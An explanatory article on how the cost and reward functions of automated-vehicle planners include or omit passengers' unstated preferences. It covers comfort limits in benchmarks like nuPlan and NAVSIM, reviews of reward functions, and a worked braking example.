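# Unstated passenger preferences in the objectives of automated vehicles

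## Planning objectives and what passengers leave unsaid

An automated vehicle drives itself for some or all of a trip. Sensors locate the road and the other people on it, and software plans how the vehicle moves among them. The technology is already in commercial use. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo has covered 200 million miles without a driver.

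The planner is the software that decides how the car moves. Throughout a trip, it repeatedly chooses a trajectory for the next few seconds, meaning a path and the speed at each point along it. It ranks possible trajectories by a quantity called the objective. Passengers may care whether the ride makes them queasy or whether the car passes closer to a lorry than they like, and the objective may not include either.

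### How a planner picks a trajectory

Planners commonly generate candidate trajectories, score each one, start driving the best and repeat the process with fresh sensor data. The number of candidates varies a lot. *Waypoints Matter* (2026), a study of how to generate them, allows 4,000 over 60 metres. PDM-Closed, a well-known planner built from hand-written rules, uses 15. It tries each of five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, on the centre line of the lane and one metre to either side.

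Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, set PDM-Closed beside a planner trained on driving data and built a selector that picks between their proposals at every step. Because the weights are public, it makes a good worked example. The selector first discards any proposal that it predicts will cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. What remains gets a score:

$$S = \text{safety gate} \times \text{progress gate} \times \frac{7\,T + 5\,P + 2\,C}{14}$$

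*T*, *P* and *C* are scores from 0 to 1. *T* is for time to collision (the seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed), *P* is for progress along the route, and *C* is for comfort, which depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits. The things an objective measures in this way are called its attributes, and the numbers 7, 5 and 2 are their weights. The gates, which also run from 0 to 1, lower the whole score if the vehicle collides, leaves the drivable area, drives against traffic or stands still.

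The weights determine how much of one objective can be traded for another. When both gates equal 1, moving comfort from its worst value to its best adds 2/14 to the score. Two-fifths of the progress scale adds the same amount, as does about 0.86 seconds of time to collision, which counts only up to three seconds. Le Large and colleagues call comfort a "secondary tiebreaker", which slightly understates its influence, but a rough trajectory can still win if it is far enough ahead on progress and time to collision.

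The collision check at the start, by contrast, is a hard constraint, a limit that a trajectory may not cross whatever it would gain elsewhere. *SGTP* (2026), a planner for racing several cars against each other, clearly separates ranking from constraints: a cost ranks the candidates, and separate checks on the track boundary and the distance to other cars determine which are allowed. Sometimes no candidate passes. The racing planner then takes the one with the smallest violation, while the selector in *Mosaic* triggers an emergency stop at 8 m/s². The two planners inside *Mosaic* originally had a gentler emergency brake of 4.05 m/s², which is also the comfort limit for deceleration in the nuPlan benchmark. Le Large and colleagues judged that too mild for a last resort. Deployed systems also use separate checks. Waymo (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that monitors every trajectory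 its driving model proposes.

Planning engineers usually write the objective as a cost function to minimise, while researchers who train a planner by trial and error write it as a reward function to maximise. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as equivalent apart from the sign. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), the planner minimises a cost with terms for path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and traffic rules. Knox and colleagues give a much longer list of what driving involves, including time, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the law, effects on people outside the car, and passenger experience. An objective is incomplete if it omits an attribute that the people affected care about, and Knox and colleagues regard such an omission as amounting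 to indifference about that outcome.

Engineers can also learn an objective from data instead of writing it down. The simplest approach is imitation, which trains a planner to reproduce what a human expert did. Inverse reinforcement learning goes a step further back: it treats the expert's driving as evidence of some underlying cost and searches for a cost under which that driving would be the likely choice. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, train a neural network to put a cost on each trajectory the car could physically follow. During training they compare the expert's trajectory, with cost C\*, to a sampled alternative with cost C, and penalise the network unless

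$$C \geq C^* + m.$$

The margin *m* grows with the alternative's distance from the expert's trajectory, and rises sharply if the alternative hits something or leaves the road. Comfort has no term of its own, so the planner can learn smooth driving only by imitating an expert who drove smoothly. Two collision-free alternatives at the same distance from the expert's trajectory get the same margin, even if one would spill a passenger's coffee. Abouelazm and colleagues can also set the learned cost to its maximum at run time wherever an outside signal, such as traffic-light data, marks a trajectory as unsafe. This restores something close to a hard constraint without retraining.

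### Acceleration, jerk and proxies

Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, measured in metres per second squared. Passengers feel it as the seat pushing against their backs when a car pulls away.

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed. Passengers feel it when their heads nod at the end of a clumsy stop. If a car is slowing at 2 m/s² and the driver holds the brake until the wheels stop, the deceleration might drop to zero within 0.2 seconds, which is a jerk of 10 m/s³. Easing off the pedal over the last second reduces the jerk to 2 m/s³ and keeps the passengers' heads nearly still.

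A planner can calculate both quantities from a candidate trajectory before the car moves, which makes them convenient proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for what people care about. But they can miss differences that matter to passengers. Under a limit on peak jerk, for example, a trip with one abrupt stop and a trip with thirty are equally acceptable.

### Why passengers do not say what they want

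Passengers leave preferences unsaid partly because ordering a ride only involves entering a pickup point and a destination. That is usually enough for a human driver, who infers the rest from what most people like, from the passenger grabbing the door handle, or from a remark about a train at ten past nine, whereas a planner has only its objective. Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo's Newest Robotaxi* (2026) reports that riders can now talk to the car, but what they say changes the driving only if the system passes it to the planner.

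People also tend not to notice comfort while they have it. Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*, asked nine specialists to write down terms for comfortable and uncomfortable rides, and they produced more terms for discomfort. Two of them said that people at ease may be unaware of the feeling, whereas discomfort is "tangible and extreme". Riders' accounts of robotaxis fit this pattern. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, mentions sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes, and passengers would be unlikely to specify in advance that they want no sudden stops.

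Asking passengers about their preferences beforehand does not fully solve the problem, because they may not know them. In *Beyond the Seat*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Makris (2026) had 29 people choose a reclined seat position and then ride in it while the car drove itself around a test track at up to 30 km/h. The average choice was 42 degrees before the ride and 38 degrees after it. The change was small, but interviews tied it to a feeling of lost control in a seat that had felt fine until the car moved.

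Asking passengers after a ride may also miss sources of discomfort. In another study in the thesis, 30 front-seat passengers took one ten-minute ride while using a phone and another while looking out of the window. Almost all bent their necks over the phone, yet their discomfort ratings did not differ significantly between the rides. Makris suggests that the phone may have distracted them, or that they accepted the posture so they could use it. The rides may also have been too short to cause a stiff neck.

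Preferences also change with the trip. One specialist in the workshop was happy for a car to stay in its lane and drive defensively, but wanted the option of more aggressive driving when short of time. A preference chosen once in a settings menu would not cover both cases.

### Kinds of unstated preference

Passengers' unstated preferences fall into six kinds. For each, the last column of the table gives a quantity that a planner could in principle use.

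| Preference | What the passenger cares about | Possible proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vibration | Shaking that reaches the body through the seat and floor | Vibration, with each frequency scaled by how strongly people react to it |
| Smoothness of manoeuvres | Braking, turning and pulling away without lurches | Acceleration and jerk |
| Motion sickness | Arriving without nausea, perhaps after reading on the way | Low-frequency motion added up over the trip |
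| Perceived safety | Feeling out of danger, whatever the actual risk | Time to collision, distance to other road users |
| Driving style | How assertively the car drives | Speed, following distance, lane position |
| Predictability and naturalness | Manoeuvres that come when and how one expects | Similarity to human driving |

These preferences overlap. A late, hard stop behind a cyclist is rough, frightening, aggressive and unexpected, so a planner that avoids such stops for any one of these reasons will also please passengers in the other respects. But a ride can satisfy one preference and not another. For example, gentle swaying along a winding road can keep jerk low and still sicken someone who is reading.

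Weights are harder for an engineer to set when a preference has no obvious direction. Nobody wants more nausea, but driving style has no such direction. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and Solernou, 2025) describes driving style by the vehicle's motion and the distance it keeps from other things. One specialist in the 2024 workshop study said, "I would be unhappy with a car that is too cautious," so a larger weight on caution would make that person's ride worse.

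### Two classifications of comfort

Researchers have organised this material in more than one way, and the groupings affect what a planner's objective seems to lack.

Makris worked from passengers' own accounts. Besides the seat and phone studies, the thesis draws on 19 people who sat in the back of a car, both parked and moving, and on a web survey with 1,115 respondents. It divides comfort into three dimensions:

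- **Physical comfort** covers bodily sensations: the absence of numbness, stiffness and chafing, and also of motion sickness, tension and feeling too hot or cold.
- **Psychological comfort** covers emotional states, namely perceived safety, a sense of security and perceived control. Predictability belongs under control, as knowing how the ride will continue.
- **Functional comfort** is the possibility of doing something during the ride, such as sleeping, reading or talking.

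Driving style is one of several factors that influence these dimensions, along with the seat, the cabin climate, the passenger's build and past experience, and the traffic. The dimensions also affect each other. For example, worry about safety makes the body tense, which prevents sleep. Makris found psychological comfort to be the most basic dimension, since concerns about the driving could spoil a ride that was physically comfortable.

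Makris calls all of this "ride comfort". Vehicle engineers use the term more narrowly, for how agreeable the motion itself feels. That sense is more useful for thinking about planners because it leaves nausea and fear to be measured separately.

Peng and colleagues first drew a model from the literature in which an automated vehicle's driving style affects comfort through trust, perceived safety and naturalness. A two-hour workshop in July 2021 then split comfort into a physical and a psychological layer, and added privacy, expectation, situation awareness and non-driving activities to the psychological layer. *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving* (Peng, 2024) pairs this model with a simulator experiment in which a defensive, human-like driving style was the most comfortable.

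The clearest disagreement is about activities. Makris treats being able to read or sleep as a separate dimension of comfort, and says passengers also use activities to regulate the other two dimensions, for instance by looking out of the window to avoid feeling sick. In Peng and colleagues' model, activities are one of several contributors to psychological comfort. Their model also includes naturalness and privacy, which Makris's dimensions do not, though predictability comes close to naturalness. Makris defines the physical dimension as the absence of discomfort, whereas Peng and colleagues argue that removing discomfort does not by itself produce comfort. If so, a planner that only penalises jerk could meet its objective and leave passengers feeling no better than neutral.

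Neither classification establishes how a car should drive. The workshop model rests on the views of nine people, all co-authors, who call for empirical validation. Makris has far more passengers, but the studies compared different seats, different activities, and parked and moving cars, not ways of driving, and only one involved a car that drove itself. *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* reports interviews that come closer to automated driving. The 27 participants, all over 60, had just taken a Wizard-of-Oz ride, in which a human driver plays the part of the automated system. The analysis sorts their answers into a third scheme of vehicle, environment and human factors. Driving style appears in all three schemes, which gives some support for looking at the planner.

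Aledhari, Rahouti and colleagues (2023), in *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles*, complain that the planning and design of automated vehicles treat user comfort as "an after-thought". That claim is too broad. The selector in *Mosaic* gives comfort a seventh of its weighted average, through limits on acceleration and jerk. It has no term for nausea, and its term for time to collision may or may not track how safe passengers feel. A planner trained on a considerate driver might satisfy several of the six preferences without a term for any of them. For each kind of preference, the evidence therefore needs to show whether objectives omit it or include it only through a poor proxy, and how much worse the ride is for the passenger as a result.

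## What published cost and reward functions include and omit

Researchers usually publish the objective their planner optimises, so anyone can check which attributes it includes. Most of the objectives that reviewers have examined come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns to drive by trial and error, normally in a simulator. Robotaxi companies seldom publish their objectives, so this evidence is mainly about research planners.

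### The first audit

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from 2017 to 2020. They included every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected driving venues. They chose ten to study closely and tried to determine each reward function completely. Only one of the ten papers described its learning problem thoroughly, so they had to write to the researchers.

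They then applied eight checks. Four are for faults in the reward function: rewarding heuristics without safeguards, ranking drives in an order that people would reject, tolerating too much risk, and containing a loophole that the software can learn. The other four are for warning signs: missing attributes, overlapping attributes, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description.

The reward functions in 13 of the 19 papers included heuristics for good driving, such as staying near the lane centre, not changing lanes or steering straight. This practice, called reward shaping, speeds up learning because the software gets feedback long before it first reaches a destination. But a heuristic can be wrong in a particular situation. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. One team, which trained cars for a racing game, admitted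 that its cars missed the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Some of these heuristics probably made the ride smoother by accident, since a car that steers straight does not sway.

For nine of the ten reward functions, Knox and colleagues could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. Suppose, for example, that a full route earns 100 points for progress and a collision subtracts 10. Crashing halfway then earns 50 − 10 = 40 points, while staying parked earns none.

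Raising the penalty to 100 corrects the order, but a car that completes one trip in three and crashes halfway through the other two would then score the same as a parked car. On a one-kilometre route, that is one crash per kilometre driven. The penalty would have to be 100,000 to require 1,000 km between crashes. Knox and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the nine published functions, and none required safer driving than they estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

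A low crash penalty can be defended early in training, because if the penalty is too high, the software may learn that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

All eight research teams that explained how they arrived at their reward functions had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained the software, watched it drive, and changed the weights or attributes until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues object that this can fit the reward to one algorithm and one set of test scenarios. They acknowledge that it also has a benefit, since they found no catastrophic loopholes in the published functions, perhaps because the designers had seen and removed them. Comfort probably gains less from this process than safety does, because a designer watching a simulation will notice a car driving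 in circles but may not notice a lurch that a passenger would feel.

### What later reviews found

The audit describes the field as it was several years ago. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of later and earlier reward functions into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Nine papers left comfort out entirely. By the review's citations, at least thirteen others had some term for it, though the terms varied:

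- six penalised strong acceleration or deceleration
- four penalised large steering angles or counter-steering
- three penalised jerk
- two penalised hard braking
- one used headway, the gap to the vehicle in front

Some papers used more than one of these. None covered everything in the fullest definition Abouelazm and colleagues found, which includes right of way, acceleration and jerk, the last two measured both along and across the road.

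Of the nine papers that omit comfort, two simulate race tracks, where nobody expects a gentle ride, and one of them is a student course project. At least two others were already in Knox and colleagues' sample, so the reviews count some of the same papers. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that leaving comfort out harms the learned driving, but they don't compare rides to show this.

Their more specific complaint is that penalties for hard braking can conflict with safety, because a car sometimes has to brake hard. The conflict is worst where designers add the terms together, as most of the reviewed papers did, without weights that put avoiding collisions ahead of comfort. Weights help, but Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for choosing them, and the right balance may change with the manoeuvre. They also found no automatic way to validate a reward function. The only general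 method they found was Knox and colleagues' eight manual checks.

Newer work has kept the four categories. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a follow-up to the 2024 review, focuses on the safety term and argues that earlier formulations were too simple for real roads. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and an overall driving score as the most common measures of performance, none of which directly measures the ride. A few of the papers take more account of the passenger by feeding measurements such as driver stress into the software.

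Not all recent reward functions include a comfort term. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses four terms, none for comfort: distance covered along the lane, speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, a penalty for drifting from the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty for finishing, crashing or leaving the road. *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives comfort a weight of 0.15, against 0.9 for progress. Changing the weights had only a minor effect on its benchmark performance, but removing whole terms caused a noticeable drop, with progress mattering most. Passengers might have noticed effects other than those the benchmark measured.

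Designers have practical reasons to leave attributes out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises them to include only the terms that a task needs, because extra terms make tuning harder, give the learner conflicting signals and can obscure the main goal. This advice is sensible for training a car to cross a junction in simulation, but it also tends to exclude attributes whose absence does not affect the success rate.

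### Comfort terms in hand-written planning costs

Planners that do not learn by trial and error have a somewhat better record of including comfort. Elsner (2018), in *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning*, reviewed how engineers write it into their costs. The usual form is

$$J_{\text{comfort}} = w_1 \int a^2\,dt + w_2 \int \dot a^2\,dt,$$

where *a* is acceleration, $\dot a$ is jerk, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. Squaring makes one strong push cost more than several weak ones that add up to the same change in speed. Other planners penalise sharply curved paths, on the theory that smooth paths resemble human driving, or closeness to obstacles, which can frighten passengers even when the car is in no danger.

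The examples in the review differ widely in how much importance they give these terms. A 2010 motorway planner gave acceleration a weight of 10, compared with 50 for keeping the right gap to the car ahead, 30 for braking distance and 20 for distance to other vehicles. A 2017 system for fuel-efficient, comfortable driving penalised both acceleration and jerk but gave no weights. A 2016 planner for a converted golf cart was meant to provide comfort through smooth paths, yet its best-ranked settings gave curvature a weight of only 0.01. When the researchers varied one weight at a time from 0 to 1, Elsner saw no clear pattern in the curvature of the resulting paths. The cart's top speed was about 25 km/h, so this may not have mattered much to passengers.

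Elsner's main criticism is that few of these projects tested their assumptions on live passengers. One 2016 study concluded that passengers would feel no shaking or jerking because the vehicle's acceleration and steering had stayed within comfort limits. Staying within those limits does not show that passengers would agree with them.

Newer work that takes comfort seriously has the same omission. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a vehicle's speed at traffic lights, trained with a reward that covers safety, efficiency, comfort and traffic signals. The controller produced less jerk than human drivers did and followed the car in front more closely. Kumar and colleagues count the shorter gap as greater efficiency, but it might well make a passenger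 uneasy. The reduction in jerk does not show whether the smoother ride outweighs that unease.

### Why leaving something out can matter

The argument against incomplete objectives comes from general AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer never wanted the vase broken, but an objective that omits something "implicitly expresses indifference" to it, so even a tiny gain on the rewarded task is enough to justify the damage. Adding a penalty for breaking the vase solves only that case, because the room contains many other things the robot could break.

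"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that side effects will be harmful on average, since people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Similarly, passengers mostly tolerate the habits of human drivers, so a planner that departs from those habits for reasons unrelated to the passenger is more likely to make the ride worse than better.

As a general remedy, Amodei and colleagues suggest penalising a system's effect on its environment, measured against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. They note that "doing nothing" is hard to define for someone carrying a heavy box. It is just as hard to define for a car at motorway speed, where suddenly doing nothing would be dangerous.

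Knox and colleagues apply the missing-attribute argument to passengers. If an objective rewards progress and ignores the passenger's experience, they say, the car may learn to drive with high acceleration and jerk. Their other example is late braking. Many people have been frightened by a driver who braked later than they would have, because they briefly couldn't tell whether the driver had seen the hazard. When the driver has seen it and the car stops safely, the passenger's fear doesn't appear in a record of collisions.

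Knox and colleagues admit that the passenger's experience is hard to turn into an attribute. Passengers could rate each trip, but ratings rely on biased self-reports, and asking after every ride may be too disruptive. Whether a passenger uses the service again might be a better measure. They also consider expressing every attribute in money, so that an engineer could add them without arbitrary weights. This would require estimating how much passengers would pay for a calmer ride.

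### Two ways to stop

An omission can change what a planner does. In a simple example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has to stop within 75 metres. Under Plan A, it brakes at once at 1.5 m/s² and stops after 10 seconds. Under Plan B, it continues at 15 m/s for 3.125 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² for 3.75 seconds, stopping after 6.875 seconds. Both plans stop the car at the same point without a collision.

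If the objective is time alone, Plan B wins by 3.125 seconds. Nor is there any reason to stop at 4 m/s². For a car at speed *v* that cruises and then brakes at a constant rate *a* to stop in distance *D*, the total time is

$$T = \frac{D}{v} + \frac{v}{2a}.$$

Braking harder always reduces it. The time-only optimum is therefore the hardest braking that the car can manage.

| Stop | Braking | Total time | Squared acceleration summed over time |
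| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 1.5 m/s² | 10 s | 22.5 |
| Plan B | 4 m/s² | 6.875 s | 60 |
| Harder still | 8 m/s² | 5.94 s | 120 |

Adding a comfort term, the weight *w* times the last column, brings the cost of Plan A to 10 + 22.5*w* and that of Plan B to 6.875 + 60*w*. Plan A then has the lower cost when *w* exceeds 3.125/37.5, or about 0.083. A weight that looks negligible can still reverse the decision, because its effect depends on its product with the attribute. For the same reason, the 0.15 in *Driving is a Game* is not enough alone to determine how much comfort counts there.

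The planner could also choose a braking rate between the two plans. The last column equals *av*, so the full cost is $D/v + v/(2a) + wav$, and its minimum is at

$$a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2w}}.$$

At *w* = 0.083, the best braking rate is about 2.4 m/s². Plan A, the gentlest stop that fits into 75 metres, becomes the best once *w* reaches about 0.22. So omitting the comfort term produces the most violent stop available, while a small term produces a firm stop and a larger one a gentle stop.

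The choice between the plans also depends on the form of the comfort term. Both plans brake within nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s². If the car also applies the brake gradually enough to stay within the jerk limit, a comfort score based only on limits rates the plans equally, and Plan B again scores higher overall because it takes less time.

Squared acceleration also fails to capture some passenger preferences. Suppose *w* is 0.22 and the passenger sees a stationary queue from 200 metres away. The best braking rate is still 1.5 m/s², so the car starts to brake 75 metres from the queue, after more than eight seconds at full speed. The braking is gentle, but a nervous passenger may spend those eight seconds wondering whether the car has noticed the queue, which is the fear that Knox and colleagues describe.

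Sometimes an omission leaves two plans tied instead of favouring the wrong one. If the car is stopping at a light that will stay red for another 20 seconds, Plan B saves no time on the trip. A planner that minimises total trip time then scores both plans equally, and the ride depends on details such as how the planner breaks ties. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* comes close to this case. Its distance term is the same for both plans, and so is its speed term, because speed summed over time is distance. The plans tie exactly unless training discounts later rewards, as reinforcement learning usually does. Discounting favours Plan B because it covers the distance sooner.

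### When the loss is guaranteed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of the argument. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that depends on only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. They assume that:

- the person's utility always rises when any attribute rises
- a shared constraint limits the attributes, and every increase in any of them uses up some of it
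- each attribute has a minimum value
- the robot's objective also rises with each attribute it includes, and the robot eventually optimises that objective fully

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly to raise an included attribute and score better, so the state would not be final.

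This alone need not leave the person worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem's condition for a guaranteed loss is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, full optimisation takes the person's utility below any given level. One set of sufficient conditions is that each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to what it uses up, that the attributes contribute separately to both utility and the constraint, and that each further unit always uses up at least some fixed minimum amount.

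The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, drew the general lesson from the paper that things people forget to specify usually end up at extreme values. Whether this happens in driving depends on which of the assumptions hold.

The trade-off assumption fits the stopping example well. Braking harder saves time, but with diminishing returns. Going from 1.5 to 4 m/s² saves 3.125 seconds, while going from 4 to 8 m/s² saves less than one. Other attributes conflict much less. A car that leaves a long gap to the vehicle in front has a longer time to collision and can also brake more gently, so a planner that optimises only time to collision will often provide gentler braking too. Comfort is at risk mainly where a worse ride improves something the objective includes.

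The assumption that more is always better is true of freedom from nausea but not of caution, because some passengers want less caution. An engineer could replace caution in the objective with closeness to the passenger's preferred driving style, but would then need to know that style.

There is also a limit to how uncomfortable a ride can get. An ordinary car on a dry road cannot brake much harder than about 10 m/s², and separate safety checks may rule out some manoeuvres far gentler than that. The first theorem would still predict the worst permitted ride, but whether that ride leaves a passenger worse off than not travelling depends on the passenger. Someone who gets carsick easily may be worse off after a ride that others barely notice.

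For many planners, the least realistic assumption is that they fully optimise their objective. PDM-Closed, for instance, chooses among only 15 candidate trajectories. If its designers include no violent trajectories, it cannot choose one, even if its objective gives little weight to comfort. Some of a planner's comfort may therefore come from the choice of candidates rather than from the objective.

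Engineers also revise objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) shows that regular revision can prevent the loss if the system changes the world slowly enough between revisions and does not waste resources, and if the person always includes the attributes that currently matter most. The trial and error that Knox and colleagues criticise is an informal version of this. In the paper's reviews, published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer objected that engineers already build systems for specific tasks and that testing the objective is part of the job. Another pointed out that choosing the attributes that matter most requires knowing what the person wants. This second objection applies strongly to passengers, who often do not say what they want.

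Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. A parked car is perfectly smooth, so a car that had to keep its smoothness constant could never start moving.

The theorem is therefore useful for finding possible problems, but it is a poor basis for predicting that a planner will drive badly just because it lacks a comfort term.

### Whether safe driving is comfortable anyway

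Elsner ends the 2018 review by suggesting that a robust and safe planner that obeys every traffic rule may turn out to be "inherently comfortable for the majority of people". That would make much of the concern about unstated preferences unimportant.

This is partly true. A planner that leaves large gaps and slows early for hazards will rarely need to brake hard, and speed limits reduce the sideways forces in many bends. In benchmark tests covered in the next section, one planner rode smoothly without a comfort term.

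But many different plans can be safe and legal, as Plans A and B both are. Elsner's own review says that computers can react faster than people, which is another good reason for doubt. At 15 m/s, a car whose planner takes 0.6 seconds to respond, the figure for the 2010 motorway planner, travels 9 metres before it responds. With a human driver who needs 1.5 seconds, it travels 22.5 metres. The planner can therefore safely drive closer to things than a human driver could, and a passenger who judges the gap by human standards may be frightened. Faster reactions make this problem worse unless the designer adds a margin for the passenger's benefit.

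Elsner says the idea may eventually prove true and calls for more field tests with live passengers to find out what they need. The review has no such tests to support the idea. The narrower claim, that cautious driving removes much of the roughness without a separate comfort term, is more plausible than the full claim.

### What experts think a planner should consider

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. They asked open questions about what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and which moral aspects it should take into account.

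The experts' answers fell into 13 categories of reasons, including comfort and user experience, to which four experts contributed. Safety came up far more often, and when the experts discussed a car stuck behind a cyclist with a passenger late for a meeting, they consistently put safety first. They treated comfort as something to balance against efficiency and public acceptance.

One expert argued for including comfort in the objective on safety grounds, because anxious passengers may override the system and a sudden takeover can be dangerous. The argument is strongest for cars in which someone can take the wheel, and weaker for a robotaxi whose passengers can only ask it to pull over.

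These expert opinions suggest that published comfort terms are too narrow, but they do not show how much passengers care. Suryana and colleagues list only one of the experts as a specialist in motion planning algorithms. Besides harsh braking, the experts mentioned smooth merging and needless yielding, which one thought could confuse or unsettle passengers. Penalties on acceleration, jerk and steering would discourage harsh braking but not necessarily needless yielding, since a car can give way to everyone at a junction with very little jerk.

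## Tests of the comfort scores in driving benchmarks

Researchers compare planners on benchmarks, which are shared sets of driving tasks with a common scoring rule. Three well-known benchmarks, nuPlan, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, each include a comfort score. Researchers also increasingly train planners to maximise benchmark scores, so a flaw in a benchmark's comfort score can end up in a planner's objective.

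### The nuPlan limits

nuPlan starts each test from a recorded moment of real traffic and simulates up to 15 seconds of driving. Its main tests are closed-loop, meaning that the planner's actions change what it meets next. The recordings, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards learning-based planning*, cover 1,282 hours in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Human operators did all of the driving, with instructions to drive naturally and safely.

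The benchmark's developers examined expert trajectories and set limits on six quantities that describe a car's motion. The documentation, nuPlan (2023), lists seven limits because speeding up and braking have separate ones. Some of the limits apply to yaw, which is rotation about the vertical axis, as when a car turns a corner.

| Quantity | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Acceleration when speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
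| Deceleration when braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s (about 54° per second) |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |
| Jerk along the direction of travel | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |

A drive passes the comfort test if every quantity stays within its limit the whole time, and fails otherwise. In the overall score, comfort has a weight of 2, compared with 5 each for time to collision and progress, and 4 for keeping to the speed limit.

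The limits allow some fairly rough driving. A car that brakes at 4.05 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 24 metres, or about five car lengths. The limits are also based on drivers' behaviour rather than passengers' preferences, which would have to be measured in passenger experiments like those in a later section. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan et al., 2021) originally proposed measuring the vehicle's oscillation as well, but the final list has no such measure, so a car that sways gently from side to side passes. Even with one, fifteen seconds would be too short to tell whether the swaying would make someone sick.

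Other projects have copied these limits, including NAVSIM, Bench2Drive and an evaluation tool from the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software.

### The NAVSIM formula

NAVSIM gives a planner camera images and other sensor data from a recorded scene and asks for one four-second trajectory. A simulated controller then steers the car along it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

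$$NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}.$$

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the terms as follows:

- *NC* is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits another road user.
- *DAC* is 1 if the car stays within the drivable area and 0 if any corner of it leaves.
- *TTC* is 1 if the time to collision stays above 0.9 seconds and 0 otherwise.
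- *EP* is progress along the route, from 0 to 1, as a fraction of the most that a search with PDM-Closed found to be safely possible.
- *C* is 1 if the motion stays within the nuPlan limits and 0 otherwise.

Failing the comfort check lowers the score by 2/12 of a point, as much as losing 0.4 of the progress score. A car that makes full progress but breaks a comfort limit scores 10/12, the same as a smooth car that makes 60% of the possible progress. If the smooth car makes less progress than that, the rough one scores higher. Hitting another road user multiplies the whole score by zero, regardless of comfort.

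This trade-off rarely arises for planners, because almost every trajectory passes the comfort check. In Dauner and colleagues' tests, the human drivers passed 99.9% of the time. A baseline that drives straight ahead at a constant speed passed every time, even on difficult scenes where its overall score was 22 out of 100.

The comfort check therefore does little to separate planners. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared eight planners with results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, all of which had NAVSIM comfort scores of at least 99.9%. A shortened formula, *NC* × *DAC* × *EP*, predicted their order on Bench2Drive as well as the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for both. But Bench2Drive's driving score has no comfort term, so this result doesn't show how much comfort matters to passengers.

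### Training planners to raise the score

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, investigated whether planners that learn to score higher also drive better. They evaluated many planners on NAVSIM and found that the planners failed the comfort check in 410 of 291,504 cases (0.14%).

NAVSIM's motion model always sets sideways acceleration to zero, so every trajectory passes the sideways acceleration check, one of the six comfort checks. The limit on yaw rate is a poor substitute. In a steady bend, sideways acceleration equals speed times yaw rate, so above about 19 km/h the sideways limit would be stricter. At 54 km/h, turning at the maximum allowed yaw rate would require a sideways acceleration of 14 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage.

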